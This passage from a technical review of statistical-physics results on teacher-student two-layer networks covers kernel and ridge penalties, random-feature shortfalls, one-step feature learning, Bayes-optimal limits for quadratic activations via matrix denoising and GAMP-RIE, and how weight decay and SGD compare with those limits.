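A kernel that is more nonlinear than the teacher has too large a built-in penalty, and $\lambda^\star$ is then negative. Cui and colleagues demonstrated this with the same $\tanh(2z)$ teacher and an arccosine kernel, the kernel of sign units. Here $r\approx0.194$, but the kernel's built-in penalty is about 0.571, so the best $\lambda$ is $0.637\times0.194-0.363\approx-0.24$. In their simulations, over 30 trials, the learning curve at this value coincided with the Bayes limit. The theoretical errors at $\alpha=2$ show how much the penalty matters:

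| Kernel penalty $\lambda$ | Equivalent ridge penalty | Error at $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 0.260 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.201 |
| $-0.24$ | 0.19 | 0.180 (Bayes limit) |

The system still has a stable solution with a negative penalty because the eigenvalues of $K+\lambda I$ stay above about $0.363-0.24\approx0.12$. A search over only positive penalties will miss this solution.

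In classification, where the learner sees only the sign of the output, linear methods are very close to optimal. For a $\tanh(2z)$ teacher with two hidden layers, the misclassification rate on test data is about 0.0001 higher for tuned logistic regression than for the Bayes-optimal classifier, and about 0.001 higher for tuned ridge classification.

### Why random features of finite width fall short

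By Gaussian equivalence, feature $i$ of a random-features student with a finite number $k_s$ of hidden units behaves like $\tilde\kappa_1\,w_i\cdot x/\sqrt d+\tilde\kappa_\star z_i$, where $z_i$ is independent noise. The learnable part of the target is a linear function of $x$. The readout has to combine many features to produce this function, which also adds their noise to the predictions. A wide student can spread the readout over enough features to average out this noise, but a narrow one cannot.

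The penalty on the readout weights further increases the error. It is uniform across those weights, but the random hidden weights stretch some input directions and shrink others, so it penalises input directions unequally. An equal penalty on all input directions would be better, because the teacher's linear part is equally likely to point in any direction.

Cui and colleagues explain both effects with a short, non-rigorous argument. Ridge regression on random features is Bayesian inference under a particular prior for the function being learned. This prior is right only if $\tilde\kappa_1^2s_j+\tilde\kappa_\star^2$ is proportional to $\tilde\kappa_1^2s_j$, where the $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of the student's $WW^\top/d$. At finite width these eigenvalues are spread out, so no choice of penalty makes the two proportional. In the kernel limit, where $k_s/d$ goes to infinity, the nonzero eigenvalues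 become equal and much larger than $\tilde\kappa_\star^2$, and the mismatch becomes negligible.

The large-size equations for random features give the size of the shortfall. The table is for the noiseless $\tanh(2z)$ teacher and a student with the same activation and the best penalty.

| Samples | $k_s=d$ | $k_s=3d$ | $k_s=10d$ | Infinitely wide (Bayes limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n=d$ | 0.490 | 0.380 | 0.320 | 0.291 |
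| $n=3d$ | 0.380 | 0.229 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| $n=10d$ | 0.320 | 0.175 | 0.134 | 0.114 |
| unlimited | 0.291 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.103 |

With $n=3d$, the error is about 55% above the limit when $k_s=3d$ and still 18% above it when $k_s=10d$. Swapping the number of samples and the number of hidden units does not change the errors in the table, so a student with $3d$ hidden units and unlimited data does as well as an infinitely wide one with $3d$ samples. This symmetry depends on noiseless labels and the shared activation, but it gives a good idea of how wide a frozen hidden layer has to be. Limited width noticeably reduces the student's accuracy unless it has many more hidden units than training samples.

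### The gradient descent experiment

Cui and colleagues also trained complete networks on this teacher, with $d=500$, $k=700$, prior variances of 1 and no label noise. The student had 1,500 hidden units, just over twice as many as the teacher. They trained both layers by full-batch gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.008 and a weight decay of 0.1, and repeated the experiment 30 times. They ran a similar test with two hidden layers in both teacher and student.

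The trained networks did not beat the limit, which is the only conclusion the paper draws from them. It shows their errors in a plot and puts no number on the gap. These theoretical values help to judge such a network:

| Predictor | $n=500$ | $n=1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes limit, tuned ridge or tuned kernel | 0.291 | 0.180 |
| 1,500 random features, best penalty | 0.380 | 0.270 |
| One draw from the posterior | 0.583 | 0.360 |
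| Always zero | 0.635 | 0.635 |

If a 1,500-unit network's error is below the value in the second row, training the hidden layer has helped. If its error is higher, freezing the hidden layer and tuning the readout's penalty would have worked better.

The experiment cannot show how close a well-tuned network would come to the Bayes-optimal limit. The ridge, kernel and random-features results all use the best penalty, whereas the network uses the same learning rate and weight decay at every sample size. A different weight decay, stopping time or scale for the initial weights might narrow the gap. Finite size is unlikely to explain a visible gap, because ridge and kernel regression match the large-size theory at $d=500$.

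There is no computational obstacle to reaching the limit in this regime. Gradient descent on a linear model reaches it, and in principle gradient descent on the readout of a very wide network with a frozen hidden layer does too. If a network's error is above the limit, the cause must therefore be its width or the way it was trained.

### What one gradient step on the hidden layer adds

Training both layers is hard to analyse in full, so researchers have studied a simpler procedure that takes one gradient step on the hidden weights, then freezes them and fits the readout by ridge regression. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked out its effect when $n$, $d$ and the student's width grow in proportion. They start with small random readout weights, so that the network's output is close to zero. They fit the final readout on fresh samples,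 so that the hidden weights are independent of the data used for the readout. The theory does not cover ordinary training, which reuses the same data.

At the start, the gradient step changes the weights of hidden unit $i$ by an amount proportional to

$$a_i\,\frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^n y_\mu\,\tilde\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_\mu)\,x_\mu\;\approx\;\tilde\kappa_1a_i\,\frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^n y_\mu x_\mu ,$$

where $w_i$ has length about 1. The approximation replaces the slope $\tilde\sigma'$ by its average, $\tilde\kappa_1$. All hidden units therefore move along one common direction, by amounts that depend on their initial readout weights. Ba and colleagues proved that the relative error of this approximation shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. The common direction, the sample average of $y\,x$, is an estimate of the target's linear part.

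This part of the theory allows very general targets, including a wide random network. For such a teacher, the squared cosine between the common direction and the true linear part is $\alpha\rho/(\alpha\rho+\rho+\varepsilon_r)$, which is 0.46 in the noiseless $\tanh(2z)$ example at $\alpha=1$. Tuned ridge regression estimates the linear part better than a single gradient does, with a squared cosine of 0.65.

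To find out what the step does to the error, Ba and colleagues turn to targets that depend on a single direction, $y=\sigma_\star(s)+\xi$, where $s$ is the component of the input along an unknown unit vector. The result depends on the learning rate:

- With a moderate learning rate, the largest singular value of the change is comparable with that of the initial weights. For odd activations, Gaussian equivalence survives any fixed number of such steps. The first step always lowers the error below that of the frozen features, as long as both activations have a linear part. But the error cannot fall below the variance of the target's nonlinear part, which is the floor for every linear predictor. The gain also disappears for very wide students, whose frozen features already do almost as well as a kernel.
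- With a learning rate larger by a factor of $\sqrt{k_s}$, the change is as large as the initial weights themselves, and the student can break through that floor.

The large step works because it makes hidden unit $i$ compute roughly $\tilde\sigma(z_i+c_is)$, where $z_i$ comes from the unit's initial weights and $c_i$ is proportional to its initial readout weight. Averaging over many units with similar $c_i$ removes $z_i$ and leaves a nonlinear function of $s$ alone. If $\tilde\sigma$ is the error function, this average is $\mathrm{erf}(c\,s/\sqrt3)$. Units with $c$ near $\sqrt3$ therefore reproduce the target $\mathrm{erf}(s)$, and the readout only has to put weight on those units. For this pair of activations, Ba and colleagues proved that the excess error falls at least as fast as $d/n$, so it goes to zero as $\alpha$ grows. When both activations are tanh, they proved that the error drops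 below the linear floor once $\alpha$ is large enough. Their upper bound is loose and falls below the floor only for certain pairs of activations.

The 2024 paper by Cui and colleagues on one gradient step replaces this bound with a formula for the error, derived with the replica method. They model the trained hidden layer as a random matrix plus one strong common direction. The formula matches simulations of real two-layer networks at $d=2000$. In one simulation, both student and target use tanh, and the readout is trained on $2d$ samples. Without the gradient step, the student's response along $s$ is a straight line. After a step computed from $2.5d$ samples, it closely follows the target's curve.

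If all readout weights start out equal, the readout can combine only two functions of $s$ after one step. Most targets are not an exact combination of these two, so some error remains even when the step uses unlimited data. Starting with several different readout weights provides more functions and allows a better fit. Cui and colleagues also report a proof by Dandi and co-workers that, for a target with several relevant directions, one large step using a number of samples proportional to $d$ allows the student to learn a nonlinear function of only one of those directions. They cite another proof that at intermediate learning rates the student can learn polynomials in $s$ up to a degree that depends on the rate.

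### Why a wide random teacher leaves nothing more to gain

Ridge regression attains the Bayes limit for a wide random teacher when $n$ is proportional to $d$, so no method can improve on the best linear predictor in this setting.

The noiseless single-direction target $\tanh(2s)$ and the noiseless wide random teacher with $\tanh(2z)$ units both have a linear part of variance 0.532 and a nonlinear part of variance 0.103. In the single-direction target, both parts are functions of the same $s$, so learning the linear part reveals the direction, and the student then only has to fit a nonlinear function along it. The target has $d$ unknown numbers, which a number of samples proportional to $d$ can determine.

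In the wide teacher, the nonlinear part is spread over $k$ hidden directions. The gradient finds, at best, the direction of the overall linear part, whose cosine with a typical hidden unit's weight vector is only of order $1/\sqrt d$. Suppose the student were given this direction exactly and could fit any function of the input's component $s$ along it. For an odd activation, the teacher's expected output given $s$ is a straight line plus a cubic term with a coefficient of order $1/d$, so the student would gain almost nothing over a linear fit. The nonlinear part depends on the other directions, which the student cannot estimate from $\alpha d$ samples.

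A gradient step may still help a student of limited width approach the limit. It gives all the features a shared linear signal along the direction the readout needs, which should reduce the shortfall of random features. The alignment theorem of Ba and colleagues supports this for a wide random teacher, though their proof that the error falls covers only single-direction targets.

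## Quadratic activation with quadratically many samples: the limit and gradient descent

With $n=\alpha_2d^2$ samples, a learner can in principle also learn the nonlinear part of the teacher. For the quadratic activation, Maillard and colleagues found a formula for the limit and an efficient algorithm that reaches it.

Maillard and colleagues use the teacher

$$y=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\Big[\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}+\sqrt\Delta\,z_i\Big]^2 ,$$

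where the entries of the weight vectors $w_i$ are standard Gaussians, so $\Delta_1=1$. The learner knows that all readout weights equal 1. Each $z_i$ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for every unit and example, so in this section $\Delta$ is the variance of the noise inside the hidden units.

### From hidden weights to one matrix

Without noise, expanding the square gives $y=x^\top Sx/d$, where

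$$S=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k w_iw_i^\top=\frac{W^\top W}{k}$$

is a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix. The label depends on the hidden weights only through $S$, and it depends on $S$ linearly. Replacing $W$ by $OW$, for any $k\times k$ rotation $O$, leaves $S$ unchanged. No amount of data can therefore identify individual hidden units, but a learner who knows $S$ predicts perfectly.

With noise, the square also produces a cross term and the squares of the $z_i$. At large sizes the two together act like ordinary Gaussian label noise. After subtracting the mean and rescaling, the label is

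$$\tilde y=\sqrt d\,(y-1-\Delta)\;\approx\;\mathrm{Tr}(ZS)+\sqrt{\tilde\Delta}\,\xi,\qquad Z=\frac{xx^\top-I}{\sqrt d},\qquad \tilde\Delta=\frac{2\Delta(2+\Delta)}{\gamma},$$

with $\xi$ a standard Gaussian number. Each example thus measures one random projection of $S$. Statisticians call the task of recovering a matrix from such projections matrix sensing.

The eigenvalues of $S$ cannot be negative, at most $k$ of them are nonzero, and at large sizes their distribution is known. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses all of this. One could also treat the problem as linear regression with about $d^2/2$ unknown coefficients, one for each product of two inputs, but that would ignore these properties of $S$.

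For an estimate $\hat S$, the rescaled error introduced in the report's first table is

$$\mathcal E=\frac{\gamma}{d}\,\mathbb E\,\|S-\hat S\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. It excludes noise, and it equals 1 without data, when the best guess is $\hat S=I$.

### The error formula and its ingredients

The formula links the learning task to a simpler one, matrix denoising. The task there is to estimate a matrix $S$ as accurately as possible from $R=S+\sqrt t\,G$, where $G$ is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise with variance $1/d$ off the diagonal and $2/d$ on it.

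The answer depends on the eigenvalues of $R$. The eigenvalues of $S$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For $\gamma<1$, a fraction $1-\gamma$ of them are zero and the others lie between $(1-1/\sqrt\gamma)^2$ and $(1+1/\sqrt\gamma)^2$, or between 0.17 and 5.83 at $\gamma=1/2$. The eigenvalues of $\sqrt t\,G$ follow a semicircle law of radius $2\sqrt t$. Free convolution gives the eigenvalue distribution of a sum of two large matrices whose eigenvectors are unrelated. Applied to $S$ and $\sqrt t\,G$, it gives the density $\nu_t$ of the eigenvalues of $R$.

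The best denoiser keeps the eigenvectors of $R$ and moves each eigenvalue $\lambda$ to $\lambda-2t\,h_t(\lambda)$, where $h_t(\lambda)$ is the average of $1/(\lambda-s)$ over the other eigenvalues $s$. Noise pushes eigenvalues apart, and this shift undoes the push on average. The resulting error, on the scale of $\mathcal E$, is

$$\mathcal E=\gamma\Big[t-\frac{4\pi^2}{3}\,t^2\int\nu_t(\lambda)^3\,d\lambda\Big].$$

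In the learning task nobody chooses $t$. The number of samples and the current error determine it:

$$t=\frac{\mathcal E+\Delta(2+\Delta)}{2\alpha_2\gamma}.$$

The numerator is the rescaled prediction error, including noise, and plays the same role as in the linear sample regime. Maillard and colleagues write the same two equations in terms of $\hat q=1/t$.

To compute the limit, one needs $\nu_t$. For a real $\lambda$, set $z=\lambda+10^{-8}i$ and solve

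$$z=-t\,g+\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+g}-\frac1g$$

for $g$, which is a cubic equation. The root with positive imaginary part gives $\nu_t(\lambda)=\mathrm{Im}\,g/\pi$, and minus its real part is $h_t(\lambda)$. The density is nonzero on at most two intervals, so the integral is easy to evaluate numerically. A standard root-finder then solves the two equations for $t$ and $\mathcal E$. Maillard and colleagues start theirs from $\hat q=2\alpha_2/(1+1/\gamma)$.

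The next table shows the noiseless limit for a teacher half as wide as its input. The last column is for the linear fit to all products of two inputs that stays closest to $\hat S=I$. This fit uses no information about the eigenvalues except their mean, and its error is $1-2\alpha_2$.

| $\alpha_2$ | Samples per hidden weight | Bayes limit | One posterior draw | Linear fit to products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
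| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With noise, the limit no longer reaches zero at a finite $\alpha_2$ and only tends to zero as $\alpha_2\to\infty$. For $\sqrt\Delta=0.25$, it is about 0.25 at $\alpha_2=0.375$ and 0.15 at $\alpha_2=0.55$.

For very wide and very narrow teachers the formula simplifies. As $\gamma\to\infty$, the limit becomes

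$$\mathcal E=\tfrac12\Big[1-2\alpha_2-\Lambda+\sqrt{(1-2\alpha_2+\Lambda)^2+8\alpha_2\Lambda}\,\Big],\qquad \Lambda=\Delta(2+\Delta).$$

Adding $\Lambda$ to both sides turns this into the formula for a noisy linear target, with signal 1, residual error $\Lambda$ and $2\alpha_2$ samples per unknown. A very wide quadratic teacher is therefore no easier to learn than an arbitrary quadratic function.

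In the opposite limit, $\gamma\to0$, the natural measure of data is $\bar\alpha=\alpha_2/\gamma$, the number of samples per hidden weight. Without noise, the error stays at 1 up to $\bar\alpha=1/2$, then follows $4\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)$ and reaches zero at $\bar\alpha=1$. Below $\bar\alpha=1/2$, the few nonzero eigenvalues of $S$ are buried in the noise, and the optimal predictor does no better than one that uses no data. Maillard and colleagues also obtained this curve by taking the formula of Aubin and colleagues for a constant number of hidden units and letting that number grow.

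The theory also covers teachers with random readout weights. The matrix is then an average of $a_iw_iw_i^\top$, which can have negative eigenvalues if some readouts are negative. In the cubic equation, the average of $\gamma a/(\gamma+ga)$ over the readout distribution replaces $\gamma/(\gamma+g)$, and $\Lambda$ becomes $\Delta(2+\Delta\,\mathbb E[a^2])$. Maillard and colleagues only sketch this extension and assume bounded readouts for simplicity.

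### The recovery threshold

Without noise, the Bayes-optimal error reaches zero at

$$\alpha_2=\gamma-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\quad\text{for }\gamma\le1,\qquad \alpha_2=\frac12\quad\text{for }\gamma\ge1 .$$

At $\gamma=1/2$ this is 0.375.

The threshold follows from the formula by letting $t$ go to zero. With $\Delta=0$, the two equations combine into

$$1-2\alpha_2=\frac{4\pi^2}{3}\,t\int\nu_t(\lambda)^3\,d\lambda .$$

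For $\gamma<1$, a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the eigenvalues of $S$ are zero. A little noise spreads them into a narrow semicircle whose width is proportional to $\sqrt t$. Because the integral contains the cube of the density, this tall peak contributes a finite amount even as $t\to0$, and the right-hand side tends to $(1-\gamma)^2$. Solving for $\alpha_2$ gives $\gamma-\gamma^2/2$. For $\gamma>1$, there is no peak, so the right-hand side vanishes and $\alpha_2=1/2$.

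Counting parameters gives almost the same number. The matrix $W$ has $kd$ entries, but rotations of the hidden units, which have $k(k-1)/2$ parameters, do not affect $S$. For $d=200$ and $k=100$, this leaves $20{,}000-4{,}950=15{,}050$ unknowns, while the threshold formula gives 15,000 samples. If $k\ge d$, $S$ can have full rank and has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, or 20,100 for $d=200$. Gamarnik and co-workers had already shown that this many samples are enough when both teacher and student have at least $d$ hidden units.

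### GAMP-RIE

Maillard and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches the limit in polynomial time. It is a form of approximate message passing (AMP), an iterative method whose error one can predict exactly at large sizes. Its name, GAMP-RIE, combines generalised AMP with "rotationally invariant estimator", the technical term for the denoiser above. It starts from a random matrix $\hat S$ drawn from the prior and repeats these steps:

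1. For each training example, predict the rescaled label as $\omega_\mu=\mathrm{Tr}(Z_\mu\hat S)-V e_\mu^{\text{old}}$. Here $V$ is the current estimate of the prediction's variance and $e_\mu^{\text{old}}$ the example's scaled residual from the previous round. The subtraction removes the example's own influence on $\hat S$, which would otherwise make the prediction look too good.
2. Compute the new scaled residuals $e_\mu=(\tilde y_\mu-\omega_\mu)/(\tilde\Delta+V)$.
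3. Estimate the effective noise level $t$ from the average squared residual, as $1/t=4\alpha_2\,\overline{e^2}$.
4. Correct the matrix in the direction of the residuals: $R=\hat S+\frac{2t}{d}\sum_\mu e_\mu Z_\mu$. At large sizes, $R$ behaves like the true $S$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $t$.
5. Denoise $R$ by shifting its eigenvalues as described above. The result is the new $\hat S$, and the known error of the denoiser gives the new $V$.

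Tracking the algorithm's error from one round to the next gives the same two equations for $t$ and $\mathcal E$, so a fixed point of the algorithm is a solution of the formula. If the equations had several solutions, the algorithm could get stuck at a bad one. Maillard and colleagues found only one solution in every setting they examined, and therefore no statistical-computational gap. There is a gap with a single hidden unit, where noiseless data determine the teacher from $n=d$ onwards but AMP needs about $1.13\,d$ samples.

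They tested the algorithm at $\gamma=1/2$, both without noise and with $\sqrt\Delta=0.25$. Averages over eight runs agreed very well with the formula at input dimensions of only 100 and 200. The theorems that track AMP's error assume that each $Z_\mu$ is a matrix of independent Gaussians. Here each $Z_\mu$ is built from a single input vector, so the agreement also supports replacing it with a Gaussian matrix in the analysis.

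### The proof

The original derivation used the replica method and included a sketch of a possible proof. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025) gave a three-part proof of the formula in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*.

The first replaces the matrices $Z_\mu$ with Gaussian ones. For a fixed $S$ without dominant eigenvalues, $\mathrm{Tr}(ZS)$ is a sum of many small contributions, so it is close to Gaussian. Xu and colleagues gradually rotate each $Z_\mu$ into an independent Gaussian matrix and show that the average logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant does not change at leading order.

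The second part connects the Gaussian version to matrix denoising. Along another continuous path, the $n$ projections become less informative while a noisy copy of the whole matrix becomes more informative. At the end of the path, only the denoising problem remains, and the third part applies existing theorems to it.

The proof does not cover a width ratio of exactly $\gamma=1$, where one inequality about the eigenvalues of $S$ is missing. It also assumes that the labels carry some Gaussian noise in addition to the noise inside the hidden units. This extra noise can be arbitrarily weak but not zero. Xu and colleagues think the assumption is unnecessary.

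In work on the linear sample regime, Cui and colleagues had suggested that on the order of $d^2$ samples would suffice to learn a network with about $d^2$ weights. The result above proves this for quadratic functions, including those with a constant and a linear part, since a learner can estimate those parts from far fewer samples.

### Gradient descent without noise

Gradient descent uses much less information than GAMP-RIE, and for $k<d$ the loss it minimises is not convex. Maillard and colleagues ran it on student networks as wide as the teacher, at $\gamma=1/2$ and $d=100$ or 200. They drew the initial weights from the prior, used no weight decay and trained until convergence.

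Without noise, the error of a single run, averaged over 32 training sets, was very close to twice the Bayes limit at every sample size. Training from 64 different starting points on the same data and averaging the resulting matrices $\hat S$ gave an error that agreed with the limit. Since the output is linear in $S$, this is the same as averaging the 64 networks' predictions. If the runs were independent posterior draws, the expected error of the average would be 65/64 of the optimum, a difference too small to see in such an experiment.

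From this, Maillard and colleagues conjecture that randomly initialised gradient descent samples the posterior when there is no noise and the student and teacher have the same architecture. The conjecture goes well beyond the observation, because the experiments cover one width ratio and compare only mean squared errors. Many distributions other than the posterior have the same mean and the same spread around it.

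They offer a heuristic explanation. Any $\hat S$ is the sum of a combination of the matrices $x_\mu x_\mu^\top$ and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The training data fix the first part. The remainder does not affect the training labels, so it comes from the random initialisation, and averaging over initialisations should cancel it.

This kind of argument is a proof for a frozen hidden layer, but not here, because gradient descent moves $W$ rather than $S$. A step on $W$ changes $S$ by $MS+SM$, where $M$ is a combination of the $x_\mu x_\mu^\top$. This change generally has a part outside the span of the $x_\mu x_\mu^\top$, so the remainder does not stay at its initial value.

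If the remainder averaged to its prior mean, the result would be the linear fit to products, which has an error of 0.60 at $\alpha_2=0.2$ in the table above. The averaged networks reach the limit of 0.39, so the average remainder must contain information about the teacher. A plausible source is the student's architecture, which allows only matrices of rank $k$ without negative eigenvalues, but nobody has shown why gradient descent should weight these matrices as the posterior does.

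### Gradient descent with noise

With noise of $\sqrt\Delta=0.25$, averaging over starting points brings the error close to the limit only when $\alpha_2$ is small. As $\alpha_2$ increases, the averaged error moves away from the limit, and the curves for single and averaged runs approach each other. They coincide beyond $\alpha_2\approx0.3$, because every run ends at the same function and averaging no longer changes the predictions.

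Maillard and colleagues located this threshold by measuring how much $\hat S$ varies between runs. At $\gamma=1/2$, it falls from 0.375 without noise to about 0.2 when the noise is very strong. They have no theory for it. A natural reading is that beyond the threshold no student of this width can fit all the noisy labels, and a single function comes closest. Gradient descent would then find that function, whereas the Bayes-optimal predictor averages over all functions that are plausible given the noisy labels.

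Adding even a small amount of weight decay made all runs agree at smaller sample sizes, but it increased the error. So at this width ratio, none of the tested versions of gradient descent reached the limit with noisy data.

### Weight decay as a nuclear-norm penalty

*The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact theory of what weight decay does for wide students, with $k_s\ge d$ hidden units, when the teacher is quadratic with width $k=\gamma d$. The training loss is the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda\|W\|_F^2$.

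The penalty is $\lambda$ times the trace of $W^\top W$, which is proportional to the trace of the student's matrix $\hat S$. Since $\hat S$ has no negative eigenvalues, its trace is the sum of its singular values, known as the nuclear norm. Penalising the nuclear norm is a standard way to look for low-rank matrices because it makes many eigenvalues exactly zero, much as penalising the absolute values of regression coefficients does to the coefficients. Weight decay on a quadratic network thus favours functions that a narrower network could also represent.

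With $k_s\ge d$, the student can produce every matrix without negative eigenvalues, so training minimises a convex function of $\hat S$. The loss is not convex in $W$, but a known theorem shows that it has no bad local minima, so gradient descent reaches the global minimum if it converges to a minimum. Erba and colleagues derive the error at the global minimum exactly. This error is the same for every width $k_s\ge d$, provided that the penalty is rescaled to match.

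In the experiments at $\gamma=0.2$ and $d=300$, gradient descent on noiseless data matched the predicted error closely, even where that error was very small. With noisy labels, a convex solver working directly on $\hat S$ agreed with the theory at input dimensions as low as 50.

Penalised training differs from the Bayes limit in how it adjusts eigenvalues. In both cases the estimate behaves as if one had observed $S$ plus Gaussian noise and then adjusted the eigenvalues. Penalised training subtracts the same constant from every eigenvalue and sets any negative results to zero. The optimal denoiser shifts each eigenvalue by a different amount, calculated from the known distribution. A uniform shift large enough to remove the noise also shrinks the eigenvalues that belong to the teacher.

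Without noise, recovery works best when the penalty tends to zero. Training then selects the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among all those that fit the training labels. The table compares the number of samples this method needs with the Bayes threshold. The last column shows when only one matrix without negative eigenvalues fits the labels, so no penalty is needed to choose between solutions.

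| $\gamma$ | Recovery, Bayes-optimal | Recovery, vanishing weight decay | Unique fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.298 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.256 | 0.340 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.438 |
| 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.489 | 0.490 |
| 1 or more | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At $\gamma=0.5$, weight decay costs 13% more samples, and at $\gamma=0.1$ it costs 66% more. The cost is highest for very narrow teachers. In the limit $\gamma\to0$, Erba and colleagues find that the error for $1/2\le\bar\alpha\le3$ is

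$$\mathcal E=\tfrac29\,\bar\alpha\,\big(4-\sqrt{6\bar\alpha-2}\,\big)^2 .$$

| Samples per hidden weight, $\bar\alpha$ | Bayes limit | Vanishing weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods start to learn at the same point, but training with weight decay needs three times as many samples to finish. With noise, a narrow teacher and large $\bar\alpha$, its error falls at the optimal rate but is three times the Bayes limit. The error is about $3\Lambda/\bar\alpha$, while the small-$\gamma$ formula of Maillard and colleagues gives $\Lambda/\bar\alpha$ for the limit.

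The last column of the first of these two tables equals $1/4$ plus half the Bayes threshold. These values contradict an earlier conjecture by Sarao Mannelli and co-workers, whose formula gives the Bayes threshold when $k$ is proportional to $d$. For small $\gamma$ the Bayes threshold is below $1/4$, yet a matrix without negative eigenvalues can fit even random labels up to $\alpha_2=1/4$.

When the labels are noisy, the unique-fit threshold moves down, from 0.438 towards 0.25 at $\gamma=0.5$. At this threshold a student without weight decay can only just fit the noise, and its test error has a double-descent peak. A suitable penalty removes the peak. For wide students, this threshold corresponds to the point where all noisy runs of Maillard and colleagues ended at the same function. Their students had only $d/2$ hidden units, so the two sets of thresholds need not agree.

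### Narrower students and the path of training

The convex theory describes where training ends, and it applies only when the student is wide enough to represent the best matrix. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) analyse the whole path of training under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) for students whose width is any multiple of $d$.

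With unlimited data, gradient flow without weight decay follows $\dot W=2W(S-\hat S)$, up to normalisation, and moves $\hat S$ towards the teacher. Martin and colleagues find that with $n=\alpha_2d^2$ samples and weight decay, the late stage of training follows a similar equation with Gaussian noise added to $S$, so the training dynamics again involve matrix denoising. The variance of this noise depends on the number of samples and the label noise.

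Their equations show that the student can be somewhat narrower than $d$ and still reach the best matrix without negative eigenvalues. This fits Erba and colleagues' observation that the global minimum often has low rank, since a narrower student can then represent it too. Below a critical width, gradient flow ends at a higher loss, and the error depends on the student's width. Martin and colleagues derive the recovery threshold as a function of both widths for vanishing weight decay. For training with no weight decay at all, as in the averaging experiment, they have a conjecture supported by simulations.

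Several steps of this work are not rigorous. It replaces the matrices $Z_\mu$ with Gaussian ones throughout training, which the theorem of Xu and colleagues does not cover, and it assumes that the dynamics settle into a steady state. Simulations, mostly at $d=100$, support both assumptions.

### One pass through the data

All the results so far are for methods that reuse the training set at every step. One-pass stochastic gradient descent uses each example for only one update. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, analyse this method for a constant number of hidden units, $k$ in the teacher and $k_s$ in the student, without noise. Their results are in the linear sample regime.

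During training, the lengths of the student's weight vectors first adjust until each squared length, divided by $d$, equals $k_s/(k_s+2)$. This lowers the error, although the student has learned nothing about the teacher's directions. A long plateau follows, during which the overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit grows exponentially from about $1/\sqrt d$. The growth rate is $8/(k_sk)$ per unit of time, where time is the learning rate $\eta$ multiplied by $n/d$. Once an overlap reaches order one, the error drops quickly.

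These rates give an estimate of the data needed. Growing from $1/\sqrt d$ to order one takes a time of about $(k_sk/16)\ln d$, and hence

$$n\approx\frac{k_sk}{16\,\eta}\,d\ln d .$$

Bocchi and colleagues checked their equations against simulations with $d=10{,}000$, $k=3$, $k_s=6$ and $\eta=0.01$. At these settings the estimate is about ten million examples, or 350 per hidden weight of the teacher. Much of that number is due to the small learning rate, which keeps the dynamics close to gradient flow. The factor $\ln d$, however, comes from the random initialisation, so no fixed multiple of $d$ samples is enough when $d$ is large.

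Bocchi and colleagues conclude that extra hidden units in the student shorten the plateau only modestly. The student's units do not interact on the plateau, so a wider student mainly has more chances that one of its units starts with a favourable overlap. At the same learning rate, a wider student's overlaps grow more slowly, so a fair comparison has to tune the learning rate for each width.

After the plateau, a student with $k_s\ge k$ and more than one hidden unit can reach zero error at a continuous family of weight matrices, related by rotations of its hidden units. Training always ends at the member closest to the starting weights, because the dynamics conserve a quantity that fixes the rotation. All members compute the same function, so the error is the same whichever one training reaches. In the averaging experiment of Maillard and colleagues below $\alpha_2=0.375$, however, the solutions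 that fit the training data also differ in $S$, and how far a single network is from the limit depends on which solution gradient descent reaches.

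## General activations with quadratically many samples: when hidden units can be recovered and when training fails to

With a quadratic activation and Gaussian weights, a learner cannot recover the individual hidden units from any amount of data, because rotating them leaves the output unchanged. Most other activations lack this symmetry, so a learner can recover the hidden units from $n=\alpha_2d^2$ samples, and must do so to learn the whole teacher. Barbier and colleagues derived a formula for the Bayes-optimal error in this case, and their experiments show that samplers and gradient-based training often stall at errors far above it.

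Throughout this section, the hidden weights have mean zero and variance 1, the readouts have a mean square of 1 but may have a nonzero mean, and all errors exclude label noise.

### Splitting the activation by degree

An activation with finite variance is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$. These polynomials are uncorrelated when $z$ is a standard Gaussian. Let $c_\ell$ be the variance of the degree-$\ell$ part. Then $c_1=\kappa_1^2$, and the variances of the higher-degree parts add up to $\kappa_\star^2$. For $\tanh(2z)$, the linear part has variance 0.532, the quadratic part is zero because the function is odd, and the rest has variance 0.103. For ReLU with its mean subtracted, the linear part has variance 0.250, the quadratic part 0.080 and the rest 0.011.

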